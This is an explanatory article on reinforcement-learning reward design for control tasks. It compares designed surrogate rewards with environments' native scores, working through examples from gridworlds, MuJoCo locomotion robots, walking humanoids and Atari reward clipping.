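# Training Reinforcement-Learning Controllers on a Designed Surrogate Reward and Scoring Them on the Environment's Native Reward

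## What are the surrogate and native rewards, and why do designers separate them?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In control work, such as walking robots, traffic lights or insulin pumps, designers often train the controller on a formula they wrote for the purpose, called the surrogate reward, and then judge the result by a different score that comes with the environment, called the native reward. Using two measures is risky because a controller may do well on one and badly on the other, but there is a precise argument for doing it, and there are also practical reasons.

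### A controller, its reward and its return

Balancing a pole on a cart is the usual first example. The pole stands on a free joint, and the controller keeps it from falling by pushing the cart left or right along a frictionless track. In *Cart Pole*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium library of test environments, the state at each moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two pushes are the actions. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

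The controller receives a reward of +1 at every time step. A run, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so it equals the number of steps survived, up to 500.

Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a 100-step run has a discounted return of about 63 and a full 500-step run about 99. The full run lasts five times as long, but its discounted return is only about 1.6 times as large.

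The reward that comes with an environment is also a design choice. Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same task: 0 at every step except the one where the run fails, which gets −1. Under this reward, only discounting separates early failures from late ones. Without it, runs that fail at step 10 and step 490 both return −1. With γ = 0.99, the early failure returns about −0.9 and the late one about −0.007.

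### Three things that can come apart

Suppose a designer finds training slow and writes a new reward formula for the cart that gives one point per step, minus an amount that grows with the pole's tilt and the cart's distance from the centre. This is a surrogate reward. It is also a closed-form reward, meaning an explicit formula in quantities that a sensor or simulator can supply. The native reward is still the number of steps.

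The designer wants a steady pole over a cart that stays near the middle of the track, and neither reward captures exactly that. A policy that lets the cart drift outward to 2.3 units at step 500 earns the full native score, although the run would have failed moments later. The intended behaviour may never have been written down as a formula. The gap exists because the person with the goal is separate from the program that maximises reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, treats this separation as the common case in practice and adds that the designer may observe more than the learner does.

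The terms for these concepts vary confusingly between papers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that write and revise training rewards automatically, gives the clearest worked example. A robot arm must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. This intended behaviour is the "task objective". The training reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The "benchmark score" is the share of evaluation episodes with a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The environment also comes with a hand-designed "reference reward", which some experiments use to score controllers instead. The native reward is whichever of these two measures is used for scoring.

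Papers use "true" to mean different things. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "true reward" for the designer's preferences over outcomes, which is the intended behaviour, and "proxy reward" for whatever the agent optimises. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) use "true task performance metric" for a score that a computer can calculate for every run, which is the native reward. A high score in this second sense is a good benchmark result, which doesn't necessarily mean the designer is satisfied.

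Papers use different terms for these two rewards. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls the native score "fitness", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) distinguishes the agent's "internal" reward from the designer's "objective" reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes the same split as two roles, guidance and evaluation, which conventional practice gives to a single formula. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system in which a language model writes the reward code, and uses "fitness", "task metric" and "ground-truth reward" more or less interchangeably.

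| Work | Surrogate reward | Native reward | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2009 | reward function | fitness | no separate term |
| Sorg and colleagues | internal reward | objective reward | equated with the objective reward |
| Bratman and colleagues | agent's (guidance) reward | objective reward | equated with the objective reward |
| Ma and colleagues | shaped reward | fitness, task metric, ground-truth reward | no separate term |
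| Booth and colleagues | reward function | true task performance metric | expert's intent |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | reward function | benchmark score or reference reward | task objective |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | proxy reward | no separate term | true reward |

The early theory assumes that the designer's score captures what the designer wants, and it does not represent the intended behaviour separately. Its results hold only under that assumption.

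A surrogate reward is also different from a surrogate model, which replaces the environment's dynamics rather than its reward. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026), for example, uses a learned model in place of a fluid simulation. The model runs 25.6 times faster than the full simulation on average.

### The reward design problem

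Singh and colleagues turned the choice of a training reward into an optimisation problem in 2009. In the notation that later work settled on, the designer looks for

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here R ranges over the rewards the designer is willing to consider. A is the learning procedure, which takes a reward and produces a trained policy; it includes the algorithm, its settings, the environment and the training time. F is the native score of that policy. E is the average over random starting states, random exploration and, if the controller has to work in several environments, the random choice of environment. The values of R affect the score only through the policy that training produces, so a reward in the millions of points and one in fractions of a point are equally good if training on them leads to equally good behaviour.

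The 2009 formulation applies F to the learner's whole history, so poor early behaviour counts against a reward. Ma and colleagues apply F only to the finished policy, so slow learning matters only if training stops before the policy is good.

The obvious candidate is R = F, which rewards the learner at each step with exactly what the score counts. If that reward is among the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well by definition. A learner without limits cannot do strictly better with another reward, because training on the native score already leads it to the policy with the highest native score. Bratman and colleagues list both facts as established results. Any advantage of a different reward must therefore come from some limitation of the learner.

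Limited time is the most common shortcoming. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), most simulated agents did not live long enough to learn an optimal policy. A simple reward for fitness would have led them to one if they had had enough time, an unchanging environment and an algorithm sure to converge. But an agent that spends most of its life learning gains little fitness in that time, so a reward that speeds up learning can raise its lifetime score without changing the policy it would eventually learn.

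Sorg and colleagues varied a different limit, the fixed number of steps an agent looks ahead when planning, and measured how much a substitute reward helped at each depth. Their agent, a bird, searches for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors in a 3×3 grid, and a new worm appears in another corridor after each meal. From some positions, the bird needs to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. The native reward is 1 for each worm, and the substitute adds a bonus for actions that the agent has not taken recently in its current state. An agent with no look-ahead behaves randomly whatever the reward, and one that looks eight or more steps ahead behaves optimally on the native reward alone. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases letting an agent match or beat one that looked two steps further ahead on the native reward.

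Singh and colleagues then hid the worm until the bird stood on top of it. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments, agents that trained on the native reward ate 1.086 worms, agents that moved at random ate 60.51, and agents with the best reward in the search ate 408.70. That reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the term 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. More time would not have helped the agents trained on the native reward. The agent's model of the world treated its current observation as complete, so the agent kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. The 1 − 1/c term made up for this faulty model by keeping the agent wandering.

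### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

The best-known small example of the reward design problem comes from the 2009 paper, in which Singh and colleagues built a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps in them. Food sits in one corner and water in another. These corners are chosen at random for each new agent and stay fixed for its lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, though moves sometimes fail, and it can eat at the food's location or drink at the water's.

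Eating makes the agent not hungry for one step. Drinking makes it not thirsty, and on each later step it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1, so a drink lasts about ten steps. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness, the native score, rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but an agent that only sought food would soon become thirsty and be unable to eat.

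Each agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated discounted returns, with one entry for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state, with γ = 0.99. The agent mostly took the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. Its state contained its location, hunger and thirst.

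The candidate rewards ignored location. Each assigned one number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and a coarse grid of values gave 3,240 candidates. For every candidate, the experimenters simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps in randomly drawn environments and averaged the fitness, keeping the best result over several learning rates and exploration rates. The winner was this:

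| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The larger value for being fed and thirsty looks odd, but it should matter little, because agents spend so few steps fed that the analysis of thirst excluded those steps. The comparison in the top row is more informative because agents spend most of their lives hungry, and it shows that thirst makes a hungry step worse by 0.04.

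To measure how much this small penalty helped, Singh and colleagues compared the winning reward with rewards that depend on fitness alone. The simplest of these give some reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, and even the best of them did very poorly. A more flexible kind, which can use any two values for being fed and being hungry, did better. This is probably because the agent's table of estimates starts close to zero. If hunger carries a small penalty, the estimate for each action the agent tries falls below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A reward of zero for hunger doesn't encourage exploration in this way.

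Still, many rewards outside the fitness-only family beat its best member, and all of them penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties around that value did better than ignoring thirst. The best reward produced agents that moved back and forth between food and water. Each agent had to learn where food and water were, because the reward contained no information about their locations. The reward instead encoded a fact common to every environment, that drinking improves fitness later.

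Agents trained on other candidate rewards were free of thirst far more of the time but scored badly because they did not eat often enough. Under the winning reward, an agent that waits at the water loses about 0.01 a step, so it has a reason to go and eat. If that one entry were 0.5 instead of −0.01, the same agent would collect close to 0.5 a step for staying there and drinking, roughly what it would get for a meal, and would have almost no reason to leave. Better learning would not help, because staying by the water would be close to the best policy for the reward as written.

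In a companion experiment, an agent had to open a closed box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could earn fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box (−0.01) than for other situations (−0.05). Agents trained on this reward had already learned to open boxes by the time food appeared, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents trained on the best fitness-only reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

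The results of these searches don't account for the computation used to find a better reward. Running each of the 3,240 Hungry-Thirsty candidates for one lifetime takes 243 million steps, and the experiment ran many lifetimes per candidate. A designer with that much computation might do better to spend it on longer training with the native reward. Bratman and colleagues formally distinguish "weak mitigation", where a better training reward exists, from "strong mitigation", where the benefit of that reward justifies the computation needed to find it. The 2009 results establish only weak mitigation. Bratman and colleagues showed strong mitigation in small gridworlds and in the board game Othello, using agents that adjusted their own reward while acting. Researchers have since used the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld to study how people tune rewards by hand, and programs now do much of the searching.

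### Practical reasons for a surrogate

Designers write a surrogate because the native reward is hard to train on, usually because it is sparse. Few begin from an optimisation problem over rewards. Booth and colleagues give the typical example of a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Until the learner succeeds by accident, every policy it tries returns zero, so it cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. An arm that has to grasp, lift and hold a cube may take a very long time to succeed by accident, but a reward for moving the gripper closer to the cube lets it start improving immediately.

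In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this, writing that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues point out that practitioners seldom follow this advice and that Sutton and Barto depart from it too, since one of the textbook's algorithms adds a reward bonus for actions the agent has not tried recently.

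Designers also use surrogates because the native reward can arrive too late. Drivers care about how long their journeys take, but a journey time is known only when the journey ends, and by then a traffic light has changed many times. Queue lengths can be measured immediately. *Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a closed-form reward based on the queue length q of each stretch of road. The reward is zero while traffic flows freely, −q in light congestion, and −q times a large weight in heavy congestion. The controller receives the sum over the region. *FitLight* (2025) trains signals on a measure of traffic pressure at each intersection and compares them on average travel time. Pressure and travel time moved closely together over the training episodes. This is encouraging, but it covers only the controllers produced by that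 training, and the two measures might not move together for a very different controller.

*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that repeating an experiment tens of thousands of times on a physical system can cost too much. If the native reward can be measured only on the real machine, the designer has to train on a surrogate reward computed in a simulator and save the machine for the final test.

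The native reward may also be unavailable when the learner needs it. A benchmark can score a finished run without exposing the formula behind the score. In the problem Ma and colleagues define, the designer can submit a policy and see its fitness, but nothing more. That is enough to compare finished controllers but not to plan, because a planner has to evaluate possible futures before they happen. *SINDy-RL* (2024) addresses this problem in two simulated tasks, a swimming body and the flow of fluid past a cylinder, where the exact reward cannot be written in terms of what the controller observes. The method fits a polynomial of at most second degree to the rewards received so far. For the swimmer, the polynomial reduced to roughly one term, the forward speed, and stayed stable throughout training. The cylinder's reward, which penalises drag, was harder to fit, and the formula kept changing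 during training.

In other cases, the native reward cannot be computed from the information available to the robot. A robot that learns from camera images may not have access to the positions that define its task. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) addresses this case, in which the designer has to define a reward on the images themselves. A typical example is a task involving a deformable object, whose state is hard to estimate. Similarly, a robot that maps terrain would ideally go wherever a new measurement most reduces the error in its map, but computing that error requires the true terrain, which the robot does not yet know. The planner in *Informative Planning in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) therefore maximises a surrogate, the expected drop in the map's uncertainty, although a robot with a badly wrong model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

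## How is a closed-form training reward written for a control task?

Most closed-form rewards in control are weighted sums of a few standard terms. Some terms penalise distance from a target, effort or crossing a limit, and others reward speed or staying upright. The purpose of each term is usually obvious, but the behaviour that earns the most reward over a whole run is harder to identify because it depends on the weights, the units and the length of a time step. Designers also make surrogates by transforming the native reward or fitting a formula to it, and these methods can change which behaviour earns the most reward too.

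### Penalties for missing a target

For holding a system at a set point, such as a pendulum upright, MathWorks' *Define Observation and Reward Signals in Custom Environments*, a guide to the company's reinforcement-learning software, recommends the quadratic cost of classical control. Written as a reward, it is

r = −(sᵀQs + aᵀRa + 2sᵀNa)

Here s is the vector of deviations from the target, a is the vector of actions, and Q, R and N are weight matrices. With one error e, one action u and no cross term, the formula becomes r = −(qe² + ρu²). This reward penalizes both error and effort, so the ratio of ρ to q sets how strongly the controller acts. Suppose an action u reduces the error by u, and the reward is computed from the effort and the remaining error. The best action is then u = e/(1 + ρ/q). The controller removes 91% of the error in one step if ρ is a tenth of q, and half if ρ and q are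 equal.

An effort penalty sometimes needs a baseline other than zero. Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a small quadrotor drone on a constant bonus per step minus squared deviations from the desired position and velocity, among other terms. They measured effort relative to the throttle at which the drone hovers; a penalty on the throttle itself would have favoured sinking.

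Squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones, which causes trouble early in learning, when predictions are poor and errors are large. PILCO, a method that learns a probabilistic model of a robot's dynamics from a few trials, therefore uses a cost that levels off. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) gives it as

c = 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from the target and σ sets the width. Close to the target, this saturating cost behaves like a quadratic one. It reaches 0.39 at a distance of σ, 0.86 at 2σ and 0.99 at 3σ, and after that it barely rises.

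The two costs can rank the same pair of controllers in opposite order. For example, over a ten-step run with σ = 1, one controller might stay 1 unit from the target throughout, while another sits exactly on the target for nine steps and strays 4 units once. The quadratic cost, d² summed over the run, is 10 for the first controller and 16 for the second. The saturating cost is 3.9 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The quadratic cost suits a task in which a large excursion does damage. If any miss is about as bad as any other, the saturating cost is a better fit.

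The saturating cost also encourages PILCO to explore, because the method averages the cost over its uncertainty about where the robot will end up. Suppose the predicted position is 3 units from the target, again with σ = 1. The expected cost is 0.99 if the prediction is certain but 0.82 if it has a standard deviation of 2, since some of the probability then falls near the target. Actions with uncertain results therefore score better than actions sure to miss. If the predicted position is on the target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55, which favors staying there. Under a quadratic cost, uncertainty raises the expected cost in both cases. An algorithm without a probabilistic model does not get this benefit, and far from the target the nearly flat cost gives it little indication of which way to go.

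A designer can also leave some quantities out of the distance. *A Data-driven Pricing Scheme for Optimal Routing through Artificial Currencies* (2022) applies PILCO to the distribution of traffic over roads and gives every other state variable a weight of zero.

A reward can multiply bounded terms instead of adding them. One of the test tasks in *SINDy-RL* is to swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart beneath it, and the reward is a product of four factors. The factor for the pole's angle θ is (1 + cos θ)/2, which is 0 when the pole hangs down and 1 when it stands up. The factors for the cart's position and the pole's angular velocity each range from 0.5 to 1, and the factor for control effort ranges from 0.8 to 1. The reward is therefore 0 when the pole hangs straight down, even if the cart is centred and motionless, whereas a sum would still give partial reward in that state.

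### Speed, effort and survival in the MuJoCo robots

The standard locomotion benchmarks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Gymnasium, the rewards for several simulated bodies follow one pattern:

r = w₁(Δx/Δt) + h − w₂‖a‖² − w₃‖F‖²

Δx is the forward movement during a step and Δt is the step's duration, so the first term rewards speed. The bonus h is added for every step on which the body is "healthy", which roughly means it has not fallen. The last two terms penalise the squared size of the actions a and of the contact forces F, which some versions cap. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the default weights in its pages on *Hopper*, *Ant*, *Half Cheetah* and the humanoid.

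| Robot | Speed weight | Bonus per step | Control weight | Contact weight | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 s |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.015 s |
| Ant (four legs) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.05 s |
| Half Cheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | none | 0.05 s |

A run lasts at most 1,000 steps. It ends early if the hopper, humanoid or ant becomes unhealthy, but half cheetah runs always last the full 1,000 steps.

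Over a run, the speed term adds up to the weight times the net forward distance, divided by the time step. Each metre forward adds 125 points for the hopper, 83 for the humanoid and 20 for the ant. A robot cannot collect points from this term by rocking on the spot, because moving back cancels the points for moving forward. Potential-based shaping, a kind of added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, relies on the same cancellation.

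The effort term penalizes some robots much more than others. The hopper has three joints, each with an action between −1 and 1, so it loses at most 0.003 per step. This equals the reward for moving at 3 millimetres per second, so jerky motion is barely penalized. The ant has eight joints and a control weight of 0.5, so it can lose up to 4 per step, which equals the reward for moving at 4 metres per second.

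These defaults are one choice among many. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* page describes a version of the hopper that returns forward speed, jump height and control cost as separate rewards, and the standard reward corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0.001. A designer who wanted the hopper to jump high could raise the weight on jump height.

Bugs and their fixes have also changed the benchmark formulas. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier releases gave the healthy bonus even on steps when the robot was unhealthy, and correcting this made learning faster. Another bug made the humanoid's contact cost always zero in version 4. Two papers that report scores on "the humanoid" may therefore have used slightly different native rewards.

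### Survival bonuses and early termination

A survival bonus gives a robot a reason not to fall, but it can also give it a reason not to move. Suppose the reward per step is speed plus a bonus a, over at most 1,000 steps. A runner that moves at speed 2 and falls after 300 steps earns 300 × (2 + a) = 600 + 300a. A robot that stands still for the whole run earns 1,000a. Standing wins when

1,000a > 600 + 300a, that is, when a > 600/700 ≈ 0.86

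If the native score is distance, the runner scores 600 and the standing robot scores 0, whatever the bonus a. The surrogate reward also ranks the runner higher when the bonus is 0.5 (750 against 500), but it ranks the standing robot higher when the bonus is 1 (1,000 against 900).

The hopper's default bonus is 1 per step. A hopper that runs at 2 metres per second must stay up for at least 334 steps to earn more than one that stands still for the whole episode. The humanoid's bonus of 5 is worth as much as a speed of 4 metres per second, so a humanoid running at 2 metres per second must stay up for at least 667 steps.

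In this example, a runner that never fell would earn 2,000 + 1,000a, which is more than it would earn by standing still. But the learner may settle on standing still before it finds a stable gait, because its early attempts at running all end in falls. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) ran into this problem when training the MuJoCo robots by trying small random changes to a linear policy and moving towards those that scored well. With the default rewards, the search produced robots that stood still for 1,000 steps. Subtracting the survival bonus during training solved the problem, and the final scores still used the default reward, including the bonus. The paper suggests that the bonus was probably meant for policies with random actions, which keep the robot moving anyway.

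The bonus also lets a humanoid earn a native score of almost 5,000 by standing still for a full run, yet earlier studies had counted scores of 2,500 or 5,280 as success at locomotion. *Simple random search* used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

A survival bonus affects behaviour only because runs can end early. If every run lasted 1,000 steps, the bonus would add 1,000a to every policy's score and change no ranking. Ending a run forfeits the reward from the remaining steps, so it discourages falling only if that reward would have been positive in total. If a designer set a = −3 to encourage speed, the runner would lose 1 point per step and the standing robot would lose 3, so both would score higher by falling immediately. Any reward made only of penalties has this flaw when failure ends the run, which is one reason the drone's formula includes a constant bonus.

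The rule for ending a run can also restrict the robot's posture. The hopper becomes unhealthy if its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. A gait that leaned further forward would end the run even if it were fast and stable. The Farama Foundation recommends changing the height range for each robot. The OP3, a small humanoid, needs a range of 0.275 to 0.5, and the default range of 1.0 to 2.0 would end its runs immediately.

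### Penalties for crossing a limit

Engineers often know the limits a controller should stay within before they have a reward. MathWorks' software can turn the constraints of an existing control system into penalty terms. An exterior penalty is zero while the system stays within its limits and grows once it leaves them. A barrier penalty starts to grow before the system reaches a limit and rises steeply near it, which keeps the system some distance inside.

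A penalty discourages crossing a limit but does not forbid it. Suppose a vehicle's reward is its speed minus λe², where e is the amount by which it exceeds the speed limit. The reward is highest at e = 1/(2λ), so the vehicle should drive 1 unit too fast with λ = 0.5 and 0.01 units too fast with λ = 50. No finite weight brings the excess to zero, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the reward for the extra speed. A fixed penalty for any violation avoids this, as long as it exceeds what the vehicle could gain by speeding. However, it provides no warning near the limit and no indication of how to get back under it.

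MathWorks' example of a sliding vehicle with two thrusters, which has to reach a target position and heading, combines fixed and gradual terms. With position (x, y), heading θ and thrusts R and L, its reward is the sum of three parts:

- +10 if x² + y² + θ² < 0.5
- −100 if |x| or |y| reaches 20
- −(0.2(R + L)² + 0.3(R − L)² + 0.03x² + 0.03y² + 0.02θ²)

The quadratic part guides the vehicle from anywhere in the area, but it is weak near the target. Moving from x = 1 to x = 0.9 raises the reward by only about 0.006 points per step. The bonus of 10 adds a much larger incentive to finish the approach. MathWorks notes that jumps of this kind can slow learning but can also steer the controller towards better regions.

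### Weights, units and the time step

The size of a weight means little without the units of the quantity it multiplies. If a designer measures position error in centimetres instead of metres, the squared-error term grows by a factor of 10,000 unless the designer divides the weight by the same factor.

A reward term's weight can be a misleading guide to how much the term affects the total. Menlo's *Reward Design*, part of the documentation for the legged robot Asimov, lists thirteen terms, with weights that include +1.0 for following the commanded speed, −5.0 for tilting (the largest in magnitude) and −0.0002 for torque. If the tilt and torque terms use squared quantities, as such terms usually do, a tilt of 0.1 radians subtracts 0.05 from the reward at each step, while ten joints that each apply 20 newton-metres subtract 0.8, sixteen times as much.

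Weights do not transfer well between robots either. In the Farama Foundation's examples of loading realistic quadrupeds into the ant environment, the control weight drops from the default of 0.5 to 0.001 for ANYmal and 0.05 for the smaller Go1. The foundation advises starting with a control weight of zero and raising it as needed. That order makes sense because too large a penalty on effort favors standing still before the robot has learned to walk.

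Changing the time step can shift the balance between reward terms even if every weight stays the same. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in a given stretch of simulated motion. The speed term and the survival bonus then both double in total, so their balance is unchanged. If the designer rewards distance moved per step instead of speed, the total distance reward stays the same while the total bonus doubles, which makes standing still more attractive.

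The time step also changes the influence of a penalty on the squared change in action between steps. For a smooth motion, halving the time step halves each change, so the penalty per step falls to a quarter. With twice as many steps, the total penalty halves while the total speed reward doubles. At the same weight, the penalty then has a quarter of its former influence relative to the speed reward.

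The discount factor also applies per step. With γ = 0.99, rewards lose most of their weight after about 100 steps, which is 0.8 seconds for the hopper and 5 seconds for the ant. A designer who halves the time step has to raise γ to about 0.995 to keep the same horizon in seconds. Halving the time step also halves the duration of a 1,000-step run. The Farama Foundation suggests time steps between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, since shorter ones allow finer movements but require more actions to reach a goal. The hopper's default time step of 0.008 seconds is slightly below that range.

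### A complete reward for a walking humanoid

Rewards for walking robots have often contained more than 20 terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than ten to train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk at a commanded speed. The reward uses most of the building blocks above.

| Term | What it encourages |
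|---|---|
| Reward for matching the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds | Walking; the main source of the gait |
| Reward for tracking a foot height | Lifting the foot during a step |
| Penalty for distance from a default pose | Avoiding extreme joint angles |
| Penalties on the feet | Keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed |
| Constant reward per step | Staying up |
| Penalties on the torso | Staying upright |
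| Penalty on the change in action | Smooth movement |

The run ends if anything except a foot touches the ground. The commanded speed changes every 10 seconds and is zero a fifth of the time, which teaches the robot to stand still when commanded to. A commanded speed also removes the conflict in the runner example, because the robot loses its tracking reward if it stands still when commanded to walk or runs when commanded to stand.

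The penalties start small and grow during training as the robot stays up for longer, which Seo and colleagues found made exploration considerably easier. This is probably because an untrained robot flails, so full penalties from the start would make the reward negative on most steps, and falling quickly would be the easiest way to improve its score. Van den Berghe and colleagues use a similar schedule for their drone, raising the penalty weights steadily. In both cases, the formula for the surrogate reward changes during training.

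The robots learned to walk over rough ground and recover from pushes after 15 minutes of training on a single graphics card, and the policies also worked on the physical robots. The score reported in the learning curves measures only how well each robot matched the commanded forward and sideways speeds. It leaves out the other reward terms, which shape the gait.

Those other terms matter a great deal in practice. In earlier work from the same group, *FastTD3* (2025) trained a G1 with a reward tuned for PPO, the most common algorithm in robot locomotion. PPO learned a natural walk with this reward, but the FastTD3 algorithm learned arm movements too abrupt for a real robot and needed stronger penalties to smooth its gait. A designer therefore cannot judge a reward formula without considering the algorithm that will train on it. The 2025 recipe by Seo and colleagues partly removes this dependence,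 since nearly the same short reward worked with PPO and two other algorithms on both robots.

Menlo's experience with the Asimov robot also suggests that a reward formula has limits. The robot's reward includes a bonus for time in the air, to stop it shuffling, and a penalty on ground forces above about 350 newtons, to stop it stomping. But changing the reward alone did not produce a policy that worked on the hardware. Menlo also had to model the motors, timing and sensor readings more accurately.

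### Clipping Atari scores

Some surrogates are transformations of the native reward, often made to change its scale. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a learning rate that worked for the smaller rewards can make training fail on the larger ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that when the values a network has to predict double in size, the standard updates to its lower layers quadruple.

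Differences in reward scale became a practical problem when DQN, a program from 2015, learned dozens of Atari video games with the same settings. A point in Pong is worth 1, and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN's designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training but still measured the program's success by each game's own score.

Since most Atari rewards are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards is in effect trained to score as often as possible, regardless of the size of each reward. After clipping, two 10-point rewards are worth more than a single 1,600-point reward earned in the same time, and a gain of 1 followed by a loss of 100 sums to zero. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. There is no reason to expect it to suit a control task, where one large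 penalty may represent a crash.

Van Hasselt and colleagues built Pop-Art to make reward clipping unnecessary. The method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values the network has to predict, and trains the network on (value − μ)/σ. Each time it updates μ and σ, Pop-Art rescales the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units do not change. The training targets stay a manageable size, but the objective is still the raw score. Removing clipping this way did not lower overall performance. It did change behaviour in some games, and van Hasselt and colleagues describe some of the resulting policies as qualitatively different.

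*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports median scores, as a percentage of human performance, for a harder test in which a single agent learned all 57 games.

| | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | just under 60% | close to 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Training on the native score almost completely failed without Pop-Art, so clipping helped greatly even though it changed the objective. Adding Pop-Art removed most of that advantage. The clipped agent still had a slightly higher median, but a median over 57 games can hide large differences in the games where reward size matters most.

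A later alternative squashes the predicted values themselves, shrinking large ones more than small ones. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this method outperformed Pop-Art on Atari and became the usual way to train on unclipped rewards. It preserves the order of guaranteed outcomes but can change which option the agent picks when outcomes are random. If the squashing is roughly a square root, a guaranteed 100 points becomes 10, while an even chance of 250 points or nothing averages about 7.9. The agent would take the guaranteed 100, although the gamble is worth 125 on average.

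### Discounting as a surrogate

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many agents train on a different objective from the one used to score them, and gives clipping and discounting as the two common cases. Discounting is easy to overlook because it is usually set in the algorithm rather than in the reward formula. But if the score is an undiscounted total, an agent trained with γ = 0.99 is optimizing a surrogate.

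The surrogate undervalues behaviour that earns its reward late. Suppose one gait earns 1 point per step from the start, and another earns nothing for 100 steps and then 2 points per step. Over 1,000 steps, the slow starter earns 1,800 points and the other gait 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slow starter's return is about 73 and the other's is about 100, so training favours the gait that earns less in total.

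Discounting also changes the runner example. The runner falls after 300 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a reward that far ahead has only 5% of its original weight, so the bonuses lost by falling hardly count. Standing still becomes better than running and falling only once the bonus exceeds about 39, compared with about 1.4 for γ = 0.999 and 0.86 without discounting. A bonus that would be too large without discounting may therefore be harmless in training, but raising γ to improve foresight may make standing still the better choice again.

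The best-known practical case is Gymnasium's swimmer, a chain of three segments that pushes itself through a viscous fluid. Its reward is forward speed minus a very small effort penalty, weighted at 0.0001, and its runs never end early, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Standard algorithms did so badly on this simple reward that people arguing for other methods often used the swimmer as an example. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) attributes the poor results to discounting, which leads agents to sacrifice long-term gains. Its method trains a network on 2,000 sample policies to predict a policy's undiscounted return, then uses the predictions to improve five new policies. All five ended with higher returns than three leading discounted algorithms.

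That comparison changed the whole method along with the objective. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test. It kept the standard algorithms and adjusted the discount factor, and the poor results went away. If changing one setting is enough, the position of the swimmer's velocity sensors, which others have blamed, cannot be the main obstacle, though it may well make the task harder.

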